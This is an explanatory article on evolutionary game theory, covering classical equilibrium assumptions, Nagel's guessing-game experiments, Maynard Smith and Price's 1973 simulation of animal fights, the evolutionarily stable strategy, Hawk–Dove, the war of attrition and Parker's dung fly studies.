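# Evolutionary game theory after Maynard Smith and Price: how repeated play, heuristics and social norms replace the perfectly rational player

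## What classical game theory asks of its players

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations where one party's best choice depends on what others choose. For its first decades, its practitioners reasoned about ideal players, who calculate without error and know that everyone else does too. Evolutionary game theory drops the ideal player and studies a population whose members each use some strategy. Strategies that do well become more common, because their users leave more offspring or because other members copy them. The field took shape in 1973 with a paper on animal fights by the biologist John Maynard Smith and the population geneticist George Price. Economists and philosophers have since applied it to people, for instance to explain how bargaining customs and rules of the road arise.

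Classical game theory dates from 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. A game in their sense consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan that covers every situation in which the player might have to act. If everyone moves once and simultaneously, a strategy is simply a choice of action. The payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. In the classical theory it is utility, which can include whatever the player cares about.

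### Two games and an equilibrium

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question in separate rooms. Each suspect does better by informing on the other, yet both do better if neither informs than if both do. The game is symmetric, so the table gives only one player's payoffs.

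| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. Cooperation is therefore a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy does better whatever the opponents do. A player who cares only about these payoffs can see this without knowing anything about the opponent. Two such players each get 1, when they could each have got 3 by cooperating.

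The stag hunt goes back to a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

Neither strategy is dominated here. A hunter does best to hunt stag if the other hunts stag and hare if the other hunts hare, so the choice depends on a guess about what the other will do.

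In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed the solution that theorists have used ever since. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Let u(s, t) be a player's payoff from strategy s when the others use strategies t. If the player's equilibrium strategy is s* and the others' are t*, then u(s*, t*) ≥ u(s, t*) for every alternative s. The same condition holds for each player.

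The Prisoner's Dilemma has one equilibrium, mutual defection. The stag hunt has three. In one both hunters always hunt stag, in another both always hunt hare, and in the third both use a mixed strategy, which picks among actions with fixed probabilities. If the other hunter goes for the stag with probability q, hunting stag is worth 4q on average and hunting hare is worth 3, so they are equally good when q = 3/4. When both hunters go for the stag with probability 3/4, neither can gain by changing strategy. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may mix.

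Few people choose their actions at random, but a mixed strategy can be interpreted in other ways. It can represent opponents' uncertainty about a player who in fact takes one definite action. It can also describe a population in which three-quarters of the members always hunt stag and the rest always hunt hare.

### What the players must know

Writers often call the classical player hyper-rational. Such a player has consistent preferences and, given any belief about what the others will do, chooses a strategy with the highest expected payoff. The player can also solve any game, however long or complicated. Chess is finite, so either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force a draw. A hyper-rational player knows which of these is true, though no human could calculate it. Each player also knows the rules, everyone's payoffs, and that the other players are hyper-rational.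 Everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on without end.

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Mutual knowledge requires only that everyone know the fact, even if they don't know that the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* entry also describes intermediate notions, which theorists devised for cases where common knowledge seems impossible.

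Common knowledge of rationality does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium, though it is often said to. The stag hunt shows this. Suppose Anna hunts stag because she expects Ben to, while Ben hunts hare because he expects Anna to hunt hare. Each chooses the best reply to what they expect the other to do. Anna can defend her expectation by reasoning that Ben would hunt stag if he expected her to, that he would expect her to if he thought she expected him to, and so on. Ben can defend his expectation in the same way, and neither chain of reasoning assumes that anyone chooses irrationally. But the outcome is not an equilibrium, because Anna gets 0 and would have got 3 by hunting hare. Each player was wrong about what the other would do, and rationality alone does not rule out such mistakes.

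In 1984 the economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce, working separately, showed that common knowledge of rationality implies that players use rationalizable strategies. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the opponents, where that belief gives weight only to strategies that are themselves best replies to some belief, and so on. In two-player games, these strategies can be found by removing every dominated strategy, then every strategy that is dominated in what remains, and repeating until there are none left to remove. This leaves only defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it removes nothing in the stag hunt. The economist George Mailath writes in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?* (1998) that rationalizability does little to constrain behaviour in most games. The theory of equilibrium therefore rests on two separate assumptions, which he calls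 "heroic", that players maximise and that their expectations about one another are correct.

The second assumption therefore needs its own foundation. The best known comes from Aumann and Brandenburger's *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995). They call the probabilities a player assigns to the opponents' actions that player's conjecture. They prove that in a two-player game, if both players know the payoffs, know that the other is rational, and know the other's conjecture, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. This mutual knowledge is sufficient, so the players don't also need to know that the other knows these things, and so on without end.

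The stag hunt shows how the proof works. Suppose Anna thinks Ben is equally likely to hunt stag or hare. Her expected payoff is then 2 from stag and 3 from hare, so she will hunt hare. Ben knows her payoffs, her conjecture and her rationality, so he is certain that she will hunt hare, and he hunts hare too. But Anna knows the same things about Ben, so she must be certain that he will hunt hare, which contradicts the even odds she started with. Only three pairs of conjectures avoid such a contradiction: both certain of stag, both certain of hare, and both giving stag a probability of 3/4. These are the game's equilibria. The theorem does not determine which of the three pairs the players hold, and it applies only to their conjectures, so in the third case Anna may still hunt stag while Ben hunts hare.

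With three or more players, the conditions are much stronger. The payoffs and the players' rationality must still be mutual knowledge, but the conjectures must now be common knowledge. The players must also share a common prior, which means that any difference between their probabilities comes from differences in their information.

Aumann and Brandenburger show by example that mutual knowledge of the conjectures does not guarantee an equilibrium. Two players each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. A third player, whose choice does not affect them, takes either a sure 2 or a bet that pays 3 on a match and nothing otherwise. In the only equilibrium, the coins match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and the third player takes the 2. But in the example, the third player has information that puts the chance of a match at 3/4, so the bet is worth 2.25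 and the player takes it. All three players know one another's conjectures and their rationality is common knowledge, yet the conjectures do not form an equilibrium.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since people can reach an equilibrium by luck. Whether the conditions often hold is a separate question. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a woman buying a car who knows what the salesman expects of her because she knows the customer statistics he has seen, though they do not want to make too much of the example. Mailath says more bluntly that assuming players know one another's conjectures is hardly better than assuming the equilibrium outright.

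### Reasoning from the last round

The assumptions have their strongest effect when the same two people meet several times. If two players both know they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma for exactly ten rounds, each defects in round ten because there are no later rounds to influence. In round nine, each knows the other will defect in round ten whatever happens now, so cooperating gains nothing and each defects again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. This reasoning, called backward induction, predicts that both players defect in every round and earn 10 points each over the whole game, whereas cooperating throughout would have earned them 30 each.

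This argument troubled theorists for two reasons. First, it assumes a lot about what the players know. Defecting in the last round requires only that a player be rational. Defecting in round nine also requires knowing that the other player is rational, and defecting in round eight requires knowing that the other knows this too. By round one there are nine such layers of knowledge. If any of them is missing, constant defection can be a very poor plan. Against a partner who cooperates until someone defects, it earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, while cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32. Second, to decide what to do in round one, the players must consider what a rational partner would do after several rounds of cooperation, although the argument implies that rational partners never reach that point. A player who sees the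 other cooperate in round one has evidence that one of the premises is false.

The second problem is that people cooperate. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, notes that players in Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker's 1986 experiments stayed far from constant defection, both in the opening rounds and over time. The same happened in the centipede game, which theorists also solve by reasoning backward from the end. Szabó and Fáth, in their 2007 review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, call this conflict with the theory a "backward induction paradox" and offer two possible explanations. Either the Prisoner's Dilemma is the wrong model of what the players face, perhaps because they care about more than the stated payoffs, or the players do not meet the theory's premises.

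### The guessing game

Kindness and limited reasoning can both lead people to cooperate in the laboratory, so cooperation there is not enough to decide between the two explanations. An experiment by the economist Rosemarie Nagel largely removes kindness. In each session, 15 to 18 people sat far apart in a classroom, and each wrote down a number from 0 to 100. The person closest to a fixed fraction p of the average won 20 German marks, about $13 at the time, and the others won nothing. Each group played four rounds and saw all the numbers after each round. Sixty-seven people played with p = 2/3 and 48 with p = 1/2.

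Suppose each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7, and no higher guess is better than 66.7. If everyone sees this, the target cannot exceed 44.4, and if everyone also sees that everyone sees it, the target cannot exceed 29.6. Each further step lowers the limit by a third, until only 0 remains, which is also the only Nash equilibrium. A person's guess therefore gives some indication of how many steps they take and expect others to take.

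Nobody chose 0 in the first round with either fraction. The average guess was 36.73 for p = 2/3 and 27.05 for p = 1/2. Nagel found that people seemed to start from the midpoint, 50, and take one or two steps down, multiplying by p each time. With p = 2/3, those steps lead to 33 and 22, and almost half of all choices were close to one of those numbers. Only 6 to 10 per cent of people went three or more steps.

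Not every guess above 0 was a mistake, however. The best guess in the p = 2/3 sessions was about 25, so a player who reasoned all the way to the equilibrium would have lost to one who stopped after two steps. A perfectly rational player who doubted the others' rationality would also have stopped early. The assumption that all players can count on each other's rationality fails here.

Øvlisen's *Essays in Bounded Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (2009) describes the largest replication, which he and the economist Jean-Robert Tyran ran over the internet with 19,196 Danes for a prize of 5,000 kroner. About 2 per cent chose 0 and most guessed around 30. The two then gave some of the same people a version in which 0 was the best answer whatever anyone else did. From both rounds, they concluded that errors of reasoning explain the usual pattern better than clever players' doubts about the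 other players do, and that only about a tenth of the players were thinking strategically.

Later work suggests the same. Li and Rong (2024) split the guess into two stages to check whether people were really replying to a belief about the others. By that measure 81 per cent were not, whereas the usual method of counting steps would have given 12 per cent. If that is right, many guesses near 33 or 22 only look like the result of reasoning. Nagel's average has held up well, though. The most recent replication, *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (Wang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), had only 72 subjects, but their first suggestions averaged 36.56. They played in pairs and wrote messages to persuade their partners, and only three subjects' messages identified 0 as the equilibrium.

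The guessing game is unusual, and its equilibrium lies at the edge of the range. But people also departed from Nash equilibrium in a much wider set of games, by amounts that depended on the game. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2024) draws on more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 two-player games, each played without practice.

In Nagel's sessions the guesses fell from round to round. By the fourth round, the averages in the four p = 2/3 groups lay between 3.2 and 16.7, and more than half the guesses with p = 1/2 were below 1. The players were not reasoning more deeply, though, since the most common guess was still two steps of reasoning below the previous round's average. Nagel found that a simpler rule fitted about 73 per cent of the changes. People who had guessed above the last target guessed lower relative to the average in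 the next round, and people who had guessed below it guessed higher.

In *How Cognitive Skills Affect Strategic Behavior* (Gill, Knepper and colleagues, 2024), 141 students played in fixed groups of three for five to ten rounds, with a target of 70 per cent of the average. Their choices moved slowly towards 0, and choosing 0 ahead of the group was often unprofitable.

### Three gaps

Szabó and Fáth list three deficiencies of the classical theory that evolutionary game theory set out to remedy. The first is that it has no account of players with limited reasoning. In the 1950s the American social scientist Herbert Simon coined the term "bounded rationality" for decisions made with limited information, time and ability to calculate. Szabó and Fáth point out that perfect rationality is usually defined by what a player does not do, namely use dominated strategies. A theory of bounded rationality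 has to specify what its players do, including how much they remember, how far ahead they look and when they switch to something else. Nagel's rule about moving up or down is a small example. Szabó and Fáth also expect such players to fall back on heuristics (simple rules of thumb) and social norms.

The second gap in classical game theory is that it leaves out time. A hyper-rational player works out the equilibrium before the first move, so there is no path towards it to study. Theorists did write down step-by-step procedures for reaching an equilibrium. In the one George Brown published in 1951, for example, each player keeps making the best reply to the opponent's past moves. Szabó and Fáth regard these procedures only as aids to finding the equilibrium, though Nash had already sketched an interpretation of his concept in which ordinary people reach equilibrium through experience. The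 classical theory misses most of what happened in the guessing game, which took place as the guesses moved towards 0.

The last gap is how players choose among several equilibria. In the stag hunt, both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria, and further criteria for choosing between them conflict. Both hunters get more if they both hunt stag, but hare is safer for a hunter who has no idea what the other will do. If the other is equally likely to hunt either, the expected payoff is 3 for hare and only 2 for stag.

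Talking beforehand may help, depending on the payoffs. Suppose a hare hunter got 3.5 instead of 3 whenever the other hunted stag. Each hunter would then want the other to hunt stag, whatever he planned to do himself, so the listener would learn nothing from a promise to hunt stag. Mailath credits the point to a 1990 paper by Aumann.

An evolutionary model can predict whether a population will end up hunting stag or hare because it starts from a particular mix of the two. If more than three-quarters of the population hunts stag, hunting stag has a higher payoff than hunting hare and spreads; if fewer do, hunting hare spreads. The outcome therefore depends on the population's history and, in some later models, on rare mistakes.

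## The 1973 paper and the evolutionarily stable strategy

Maynard Smith and Price (1973) wrote *The Logic of Animal Conflict* to answer a question in zoology: why do animals of the same species so rarely kill each other when they fight? Later writers have often read this paper, which founded evolutionary game theory, as a remedy for hyper-rationality. Szabó and Fáth present the field in a similar way, as a remedy for the gaps in classical game theory.

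### Fights that stop short

In many snake species, males wrestle each other without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but hold off when an opponent turns away and exposes its side. The horns of the Arabian oryx are so long and point so far backwards that two males must kneel with their heads between their knees to aim them at each other. These fights are puzzling because winners often gain mates or territory and so leave more offspring than losers, and one might expect natural selection to produce males that fight as dangerously as they can.

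Biologists usually explained such restraint by its benefit to the species. Julian Huxley, for example, argued that the use of dangerous weapons would "militate against the survival of the species". Maynard Smith and Price objected that this explanation seems to need group selection, in which a trait spreads because groups that have it outlast groups that lack it. Suppose every male in a herd holds back until one appears who does not. If his opponents simply give way, he wins his fights and fathers more than his share of the next generation. His behavior can spread through the herd long before it does the herd any harm. Maynard Smith and Price did not rule out group selection, but they thought it worked only in rather special circumstances, so restraint had to benefit the individual animal as well.

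### Price's manuscript

George Price, an American who had settled in London to do theoretical biology without formal training in the subject, was the source of the idea that an animal gains little by fighting dangerously if its opponent will hit back. He argued this in words, without algebra, in "Antlers, Intraspecific Combat, and Altruism", a manuscript he sent to the journal *Nature* in August 1968. The manuscript then disappeared from view until the historian Oren Harman rediscovered it and traced its influence in *Birth of the first ESS* (2011).

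*Nature* asked Maynard Smith to referee Price's manuscript. In the 1997 Web of Stories interview *My first encounters with game theory, courtesy of George Price*, he recalled liking the argument but said the manuscript was 50 pages long. He suggested a short version for *Nature* and the full one for the *Journal of Theoretical Biology*, and thought no more about it. About a year later he spent three months in Chicago, where he taught himself enough game theory to turn Price's argument into mathematics. By his account in Web of Stories' *Developing the Evolutionary Stable Strategy theory*, he read only the first chapter of a textbook, to learn the notation.

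When Maynard Smith wanted to cite Price, he found that the manuscript had never appeared, so he tracked Price down and proposed a joint paper. The paper took about three years. Price wanted more mathematics, and Maynard Smith had to learn programming because they could not solve the model on paper. Maynard Smith said in Web of Stories' *Publishing a paper with George Price* that he contributed the game theory and the definition of stability, while Price contributed the argument about retaliation. He added that if Price had already published, he would simply have cited him. This is one author's memory after more than twenty years, but it fits his 1976 account, which Sigmund (2005) quotes in *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory*.

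Other biologists had already borrowed from game theory. Sigmund traces the first suggestion to the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher, who in 1958 compared the relations between species to games of skill. In 1961 the geneticist Richard Lewontin analysed evolution as a game that a species plays against nature, in which the species should choose whatever gives it the best chance of surviving the worst conditions. Both treated whole species as the players, and neither considered competition between members of one population.

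In a 1967 paper on sex ratios, William Hamilton treated each parent's mix of sons and daughters as a strategy in a game against other parents. The best mix depends on what the others produce, because a son has better mating prospects when daughters are common. Maynard Smith already knew the work because he had been the external examiner for Hamilton's doctorate.

The animals in such a game don't have to reason. They inherit their strategies, and the strategies that lead to more offspring become more common. In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* (1989), Maynard Smith wrote that classical game theory assumed rational people, whereas in his and Price's theory "natural selection replaces reason". This comes close to how the 1973 paper was later read, but he was explaining how a theory about people could apply to animals. He showed little interest in repairing the theory of human behaviour, and Sigmund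 quotes him as saying that human applications of sociobiology were "peripheral" for him.

Maynard Smith thought that game theory suited animals better than humans. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974), he pointed out that analysing a human conflict means putting money, injury and death on a single scale of utility, and it is hard to see how to do that. For animals, the scale is reproductive success, at least in principle.

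### Thirty thousand fights

The 1973 paper tests Price's argument with a computer simulation. Two animals take turns to move. At each move an animal can use conventional tactics, such as wrestling, or dangerous tactics, such as biting, or it can retreat and lose the contest. Every dangerous move has a 10 per cent chance of seriously injuring the opponent, and an animal with a serious injury always retreats. All the animals have the same fighting ability and differ only in strategy. Maynard Smith and Price programmed five strategies:

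- Mouse never uses dangerous tactics and retreats as soon as its opponent does. Otherwise it continues with conventional tactics until the contest reaches a set length.
- Hawk always uses dangerous tactics, and stops only when it has a serious injury or its opponent retreats.
- Bully attacks dangerously if it moves first or if its opponent is using conventional tactics. If the opponent makes a dangerous move, Bully switches to conventional tactics, and it retreats at the second dangerous move.
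- Retaliator starts with conventional tactics and keeps to them as long as its opponent does, up to the set length. It answers every dangerous move with another.
- Prober-Retaliator behaves like Retaliator, except that at each opportunity it has a 5 per cent chance of making an unprovoked dangerous move, which the paper calls a probe. If the opponent hits back, it returns to conventional tactics. If not, it goes on attacking.

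Maynard Smith and Price print one contest between two Prober-Retaliators. The first animal makes eleven conventional moves and probes on its twelfth. The second hits back, and both return to conventional tactics. The first animal probes again on its twentieth move, and the second retreats. The program made an uninjured Prober-Retaliator answer every probe, so the second probe must have caused a serious injury.

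The winner of a contest gets 60 points. An animal loses 100 points for a serious injury and 2 for each lesser wound. Each animal without a serious injury also gets points for the time and energy it saves, from 20 for a very short contest down to 0 for one of maximum length. An animal that retreats unhurt loses no points, on the assumption that it will have other chances to mate. Five strategies make 15 pairings, counting each strategy against itself, and the computer ran 2,000 contests of each.

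The contestants remember nothing from earlier contests, even with the same opponent. A Retaliator therefore hits back only within a single fight, unlike a player of Tit for Tat, who responds to what a regular partner did in the previous round.

The table gives the average payoff to the strategy on the left when it meets the strategy at the top.

| | Hawk | Bully | Prober-Retaliator | Retaliator | Mouse |
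|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −19.5 | 74.6 | −18.9 | −18.1 | 80.0 |
| Bully | 4.9 | 41.5 | 11.2 | 11.9 | 80.0 |
| Prober-Retaliator | −20.1 | 59.4 | 21.9 | 26.9 | 56.7 |
| Retaliator | −22.3 | 57.1 | 23.1 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| Mouse | 19.5 | 19.5 | 17.2 | 29.0 | 29.0 |

Each column shows the payoffs in a population where nearly every opponent uses the same strategy. In a population of Hawks, a Hawk averages −19.5. Two Hawks fight until one is seriously injured, so one gets 60 and the other loses 100, an average of −20 each before smaller gains and losses. A Mouse among Hawks runs away at once and gets 19.5 for the time it saves, so Mice increase and Hawks decline. A population of Mice is not stable either, because a Hawk or a Bully gets 80 there. Hawks also spread among Bullies, where a Hawk gets 74.6 and a Bully gets 41.5.

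In a population of Retaliators, no strategy gets more than the 29.0 that the Retaliators themselves get. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that Retaliator was stable and Prober-Retaliator almost stable, since a Retaliator among Prober-Retaliators gets 23.1, more than the 21.9 the residents get. They expected a population to end up consisting mostly of these two types, with mutation maintaining the other three at low numbers. On this account, restraint benefits the individual because a reckless animal meets opponents who hit back, while an animal that retreats unhurt can try again another day.

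This result holds under moderate changes to the numbers, but not under large ones. If a dangerous move caused serious injury 90 per cent of the time, whoever struck first would usually win, and Hawk would be stable. Hawk would also be the best strategy if an animal lost 100 points by retreating unhurt, as it might in a species whose males fight only once in their lives.

Whether Retaliator or Prober-Retaliator does better depends on the share of Mice, because probing is an advantage only against them. Suppose a share m of the population are Mice and the rest are Retaliators. A rare Prober-Retaliator averages 56.7m + 26.9(1 − m), while a Retaliator averages 29.0 against either type. The Prober-Retaliator does better when 29.8m is more than 2.1, which means m is above about 7 per cent, the figure Maynard Smith and Price give. If the rest are Prober-Retaliators instead, the same calculation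 gives a threshold of about 4 per cent. Between 4 and 7 per cent, the better strategy depends on how many Prober-Retaliators there already are. These figures are rough because they depend on gaps of one or two points between averages of random contests. Maynard Smith and Price add that any real population would include some Mice, because young, old, sick and injured animals avoid fights whatever genes they carry.

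### The definition of stability

The test that Maynard Smith and Price applied to each column is roughly the definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can invade. Later in the paper they make the definition exact. As before, let u(s, t) be the average payoff from using s when the opponent uses t. Strategy s is an ESS if, for every alternative t, one of two conditions holds:

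1. u(s, s) > u(t, s), or
2. u(s, s) = u(t, s) and u(s, t) > u(t, t).

To see where the conditions come from, suppose a small fraction ε of the population uses t and everyone else uses s. An animal that uses s then averages (1 − ε)u(s, s) + εu(s, t), and one that uses t averages (1 − ε)u(t, s) + εu(t, t). When ε is tiny, almost all opponents use s, so the first terms determine which average is higher unless they are equal. If they are equal, s has the higher average only if it does better against t than t does against itself.

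The second condition is needed because of genetic drift, the random change in how common a trait is. If t does exactly as well as s against s, selection does not remove t, and its users may by chance become common enough to meet each other often. Selection then acts on the results of those meetings.

The definition is stricter than Nash equilibrium. If s is an ESS, two players who both use s are in equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing alone. But some equilibria fail the second condition. The stag hunt has an equilibrium in which both hunters go for the stag with probability 3/4. Against a hunter who uses this mixed strategy, always hunting stag and the mixed strategy both earn 3. Against someone who always hunts stag, however, always hunting stag earns 4 and the mixed strategy only 3.75. The mixed strategy is therefore not an ESS, whereas always hunting stag and always hunting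 hare both are. Sigmund writes that Maynard Smith knew little of the existing work on Nash equilibrium and continued to confuse the two concepts.

An ESS can itself be a mixed strategy. Maynard Smith notes that the population can then consist either of animals that each randomise or of animals that each always do one thing, in the right proportions. A game may have several ESSs, in which case the outcome depends on the population's initial composition. John Haigh, in an appendix to the 1974 paper, showed that a game with only two pure strategies always has an ESS, but that a game with three or more may have none. A computer simulation of one such game cycled without settling.

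### What the simulation left open

By this definition, Retaliator is not an ESS of the simulated game. The first condition fails because a Mouse among Retaliators gets 29.0, the same as a Retaliator. The second fails because a Retaliator and a Mouse each get 29.0 against a Mouse. Neither type ever attacks first, so they behave identically in a population containing only these two types. Maynard Smith and Price noticed that Mouse does equally well, but still called Retaliator an ESS.

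The tie lets drift change the number of Mice among Retaliators. Once Mice exceed about 7 per cent, Prober-Retaliators can invade. On the payoffs in the table, Bullies can also invade once Mice exceed about 25 per cent, and Hawks at about 48 per cent. In *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981) analysed a version with simplified payoffs using the replicator equation, in which a strategy spreads when it earns more than the population's average. They found that a population of Retaliators is stable against small numbers of Hawks, Bullies or Prober-Retaliators, but that Mice can accumulate by chance until one of these types can invade. The population may then go through a cycle before it returns to Retaliators.

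In *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, Zeeman reports a related problem in a four-strategy version of the game. Retaliator was the best strategy but only a "weak attractor", because the game was unstable, meaning that a tiny change in its payoffs could change the overall pattern of evolution. When Zeeman adjusted the game to remove this instability, Retaliator became a proper attractor, a state to which nearby populations return. To his surprise, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies appeared as a second attractor.

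The 1973 table has such a mixture too. Suppose a share x of the population are Hawks and the rest are Bullies. A Hawk averages −19.5x + 74.6(1 − x), and a Bully averages 4.9x + 41.5(1 − x). The two are equal when about 58 per cent are Hawks and 42 per cent Bullies, and everyone then averages about 20.4. Bullies do better if Hawks become more common than that, and Hawks do better if they become rarer, so the population returns to the mixture. None of the other strategies can invade while rare, because a Mouse would average 19.5, a Prober-Retaliator about 13.6 and a Retaliator about 11.4.

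The Hawk–Bully mixture therefore meets the definition that Retaliator fails. Maynard Smith and Price missed it because they checked only populations with a single common strategy. The mixture does not meet the definition under Schuster and colleagues' simplified payoffs, where a Retaliator gets exactly as much as a Hawk against both Hawks and Bullies. A few Retaliators can then enter the mixture without loss and profit from meeting each other. In the 1973 table, a Retaliator gets only 57.1 against a Bully, while a Hawk gets 74.6.

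The simulation showed that a population of Hawks cannot last under its assumptions, and that selection on individuals can keep dangerous fighting rare. It did not show that evolution must make such fighting rare, because a population that begins with mostly Hawks and Bullies may stay that way, with constant dangerous fighting and a lower average payoff than the 29.0 that Retaliators get. Zeeman thought the Hawk–Bully mixture might help explain how pecking orders evolve. The exact payoffs also deserve little weight. Schuster and colleagues point out that no experiment can measure them directly, though they can usually be ranked.

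### Hawks and Doves

Maynard Smith had worked out a simpler game in Chicago, during the Vietnam War, and named it after the two sides in the American debate. It has become the standard introduction to the subject. Two animals compete for a resource worth V. A Hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury, which costs C. A Dove displays but retreats if its opponent attacks. Two Hawks are equally likely to win, and two Doves share the resource or are equally likely to get it. Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* sets out the payoffs in this general form. With V = 4 and C = 10, they are:

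| | The other is a Hawk | The other is a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

Neither pure strategy is stable, because a lone Dove among Hawks gets 0 while the Hawks average −3, and a lone Hawk among Doves gets 4 while the Doves average 2. If a share x of the population are Hawks, a Hawk averages −3x + 4(1 − x), or 4 − 7x, and a Dove averages 2(1 − x), or 2 − 2x. The two averages are equal when x = 0.4, so the population settles at 40 per cent Hawks. In general the share of Hawks is V/C, where V is the value of the resource and C is the loss from an injury, as long as C is greater than V.

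Every strategy gets the same payoff, 1.2, against a population that plays Hawk 40 per cent of the time, so stability depends on the second condition. If an invader plays Hawk with probability q, a resident's payoff against it exceeds the invader's payoff against itself by 5(0.4 − q)². This is positive for every q other than 0.4, so no invader succeeds. For example, an invader that always plays Hawk gets −3 against itself, while a resident gets −1.2 against it.

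Every animal would be better off in a population of Doves, where the average payoff is 2 instead of 1.2. Selection does not lead there, because the first Hawk to appear would get twice as much as its neighbours. The loss is greater when V = 4 and C = 2, so that the cost of injury is less than the value of the resource. A Hawk then gets 4 against a Dove and 1 against another Hawk, while a Dove gets 2 and 0. These payoffs make a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the whole population becomes Hawks, with an average payoff of 1.

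A Hawk's success depends on how many other Hawks there are, which biologists call frequency-dependent fitness. Reviewing Maynard Smith's 1982 book *Evolution and the Theory of Games* in the London Review of Books, Mark Ridley described game theory as a method for problems with that feature rather than a particular theory. By 2005, according to Sigmund, thousands of papers had applied game theory to animal behaviour.

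### The war of attrition

Hawk–Dove does not specify how two Doves decide who gets the resource. If neither animal can injure the other, the one willing to go on longer wins. Maynard Smith and Price devoted the last part of their paper to this kind of contest, later known as the war of attrition. Both animals lose time and energy throughout the contest, and each has a limit on the loss it will accept before giving up. If the resource is worth v and the limits are 7 and 3, the contest ends when each has lost 3. The winner gets v − 3 and the loser gets −3.

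No fixed limit is stable. If every animal has the limit m, each wins half the time and averages v/2 − m. A mutant that holds on slightly longer always wins and gets v − m. But the limits cannot keep rising forever, because once m is above v/2 the average payoff is negative and an animal that gives up immediately does better by getting 0.

There is a stable mixed strategy, in which each animal picks its limit at random. For this to be an equilibrium, every limit must give the same average payoff against it, since otherwise animals could gain by favouring the better ones. An animal that has borne a cost of x so far and accepts a little more, dx, gains v only if its opponent gives up in that interval. The expected gain equals the extra cost if the chance of this is dx/v. This must be true at every x, so an opponent that has held on for a long time is no more likely to give up soon than one that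 has just started.

Only the exponential distribution has this property. Its probability density for the limit x is p(x) = (1/v)e^(−x/v), and the average limit is v. About 37 per cent of limits are higher than v, the value of the resource. But a contest ends at the lower of the two limits, so each animal expends more than v in only about 14 per cent of contests. Maynard Smith also checked the second condition. Against a mutant with a fixed limit m, the exponential strategy does better than the mutant does against itself by 2ve^(−m/v) − 3v/2 + m, which is always positive. The University of Helsinki's *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011) gives a proof that the game has no other ESS.

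The average payoff is zero, because an animal that gives up at once gets 0 and every other limit does equally well. In Web of Stories' *Game theory*, Maynard Smith described two people competing in this way for a $10 bill. On average they spend as much on the contest as they win, though they could have made an average of $5 each by tossing a coin.

Maynard Smith explained that v is the difference between winning and losing, not the value of the food itself. The loser can look for another meal, so v is only the energy it would take to find one. Animals can therefore use up energy worth v in fighting without starving. The outcome is still poor for the group, which would do best with very short contests. The coin toss also suggested to him that animals might settle contests by some difference between them, such as which arrived first.

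The model implies that contests should vary greatly in length, and that an animal should display with the same intensity whether or not it is about to give up, because an opponent who could tell that it was close to its limit would wait. Maynard Smith found some support in a 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish by M. J. A. Simpson, in which contests varied widely in length and the eventual winners and losers behaved alike until near the end. But the model does not explain why the fish used so many different kinds of display.

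### Dung flies

A closer test came from the biologist Geoffrey Parker, who had studied yellow dung flies for his doctorate. Females come to fresh cow droppings to lay their eggs. A male mates with a female there and then guards her while she lays, because the last male to mate fertilises about 80 per cent of the eggs she then lays. Other males try to take her from him. In more than nine attacks in ten, the attacker leaves almost at once. But if he touches the female, the two males struggle over her, sometimes for a long time.

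Parker and Thompson (1980), in *Dung Fly Struggles*, compared 69 of these struggles with the war of attrition. An observer can see when the first fly gives up, but not the limits that the two flies have chosen. If both limits follow the exponential distribution, the length of the struggle should too, but with half the average. The struggles lasted 28.2 seconds on average, and taken together their lengths fitted an exponential distribution well.

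Parker and Thompson also checked whether the struggles lasted as long as the prize justified, using eggs as their unit. A male around a dropping gains about 0.23 eggs a minute, and they guessed that a struggling male uses between 5 and 100 times as much energy as a searching one. On those assumptions, the average length of a struggle implied a prize of between 1.1 and 21.6 eggs. Their direct estimates, from how many eggs a winner would fertilise, ran from 3 to 22.5. The agreement is good, but ranges this wide would probably overlap anyway.

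The fit broke down when Parker and Thompson separated the struggles by type. The male who already held the female won 52 times and the attacker 17, whereas in the model both have the same chance. During egg-laying, the struggles that attackers won lasted 37.9 seconds on average, and their durations did not follow an exponential distribution. The durations of struggles that holders won during mating did follow one, but they were so short that the prize value they implied barely overlapped with the direct estimate. Parker and Thompson concluded that the flies were probably not playing a war of attrition, and that a struggle more likely lets each male find out how strong he is compared with his opponent, after which the weaker one leaves.

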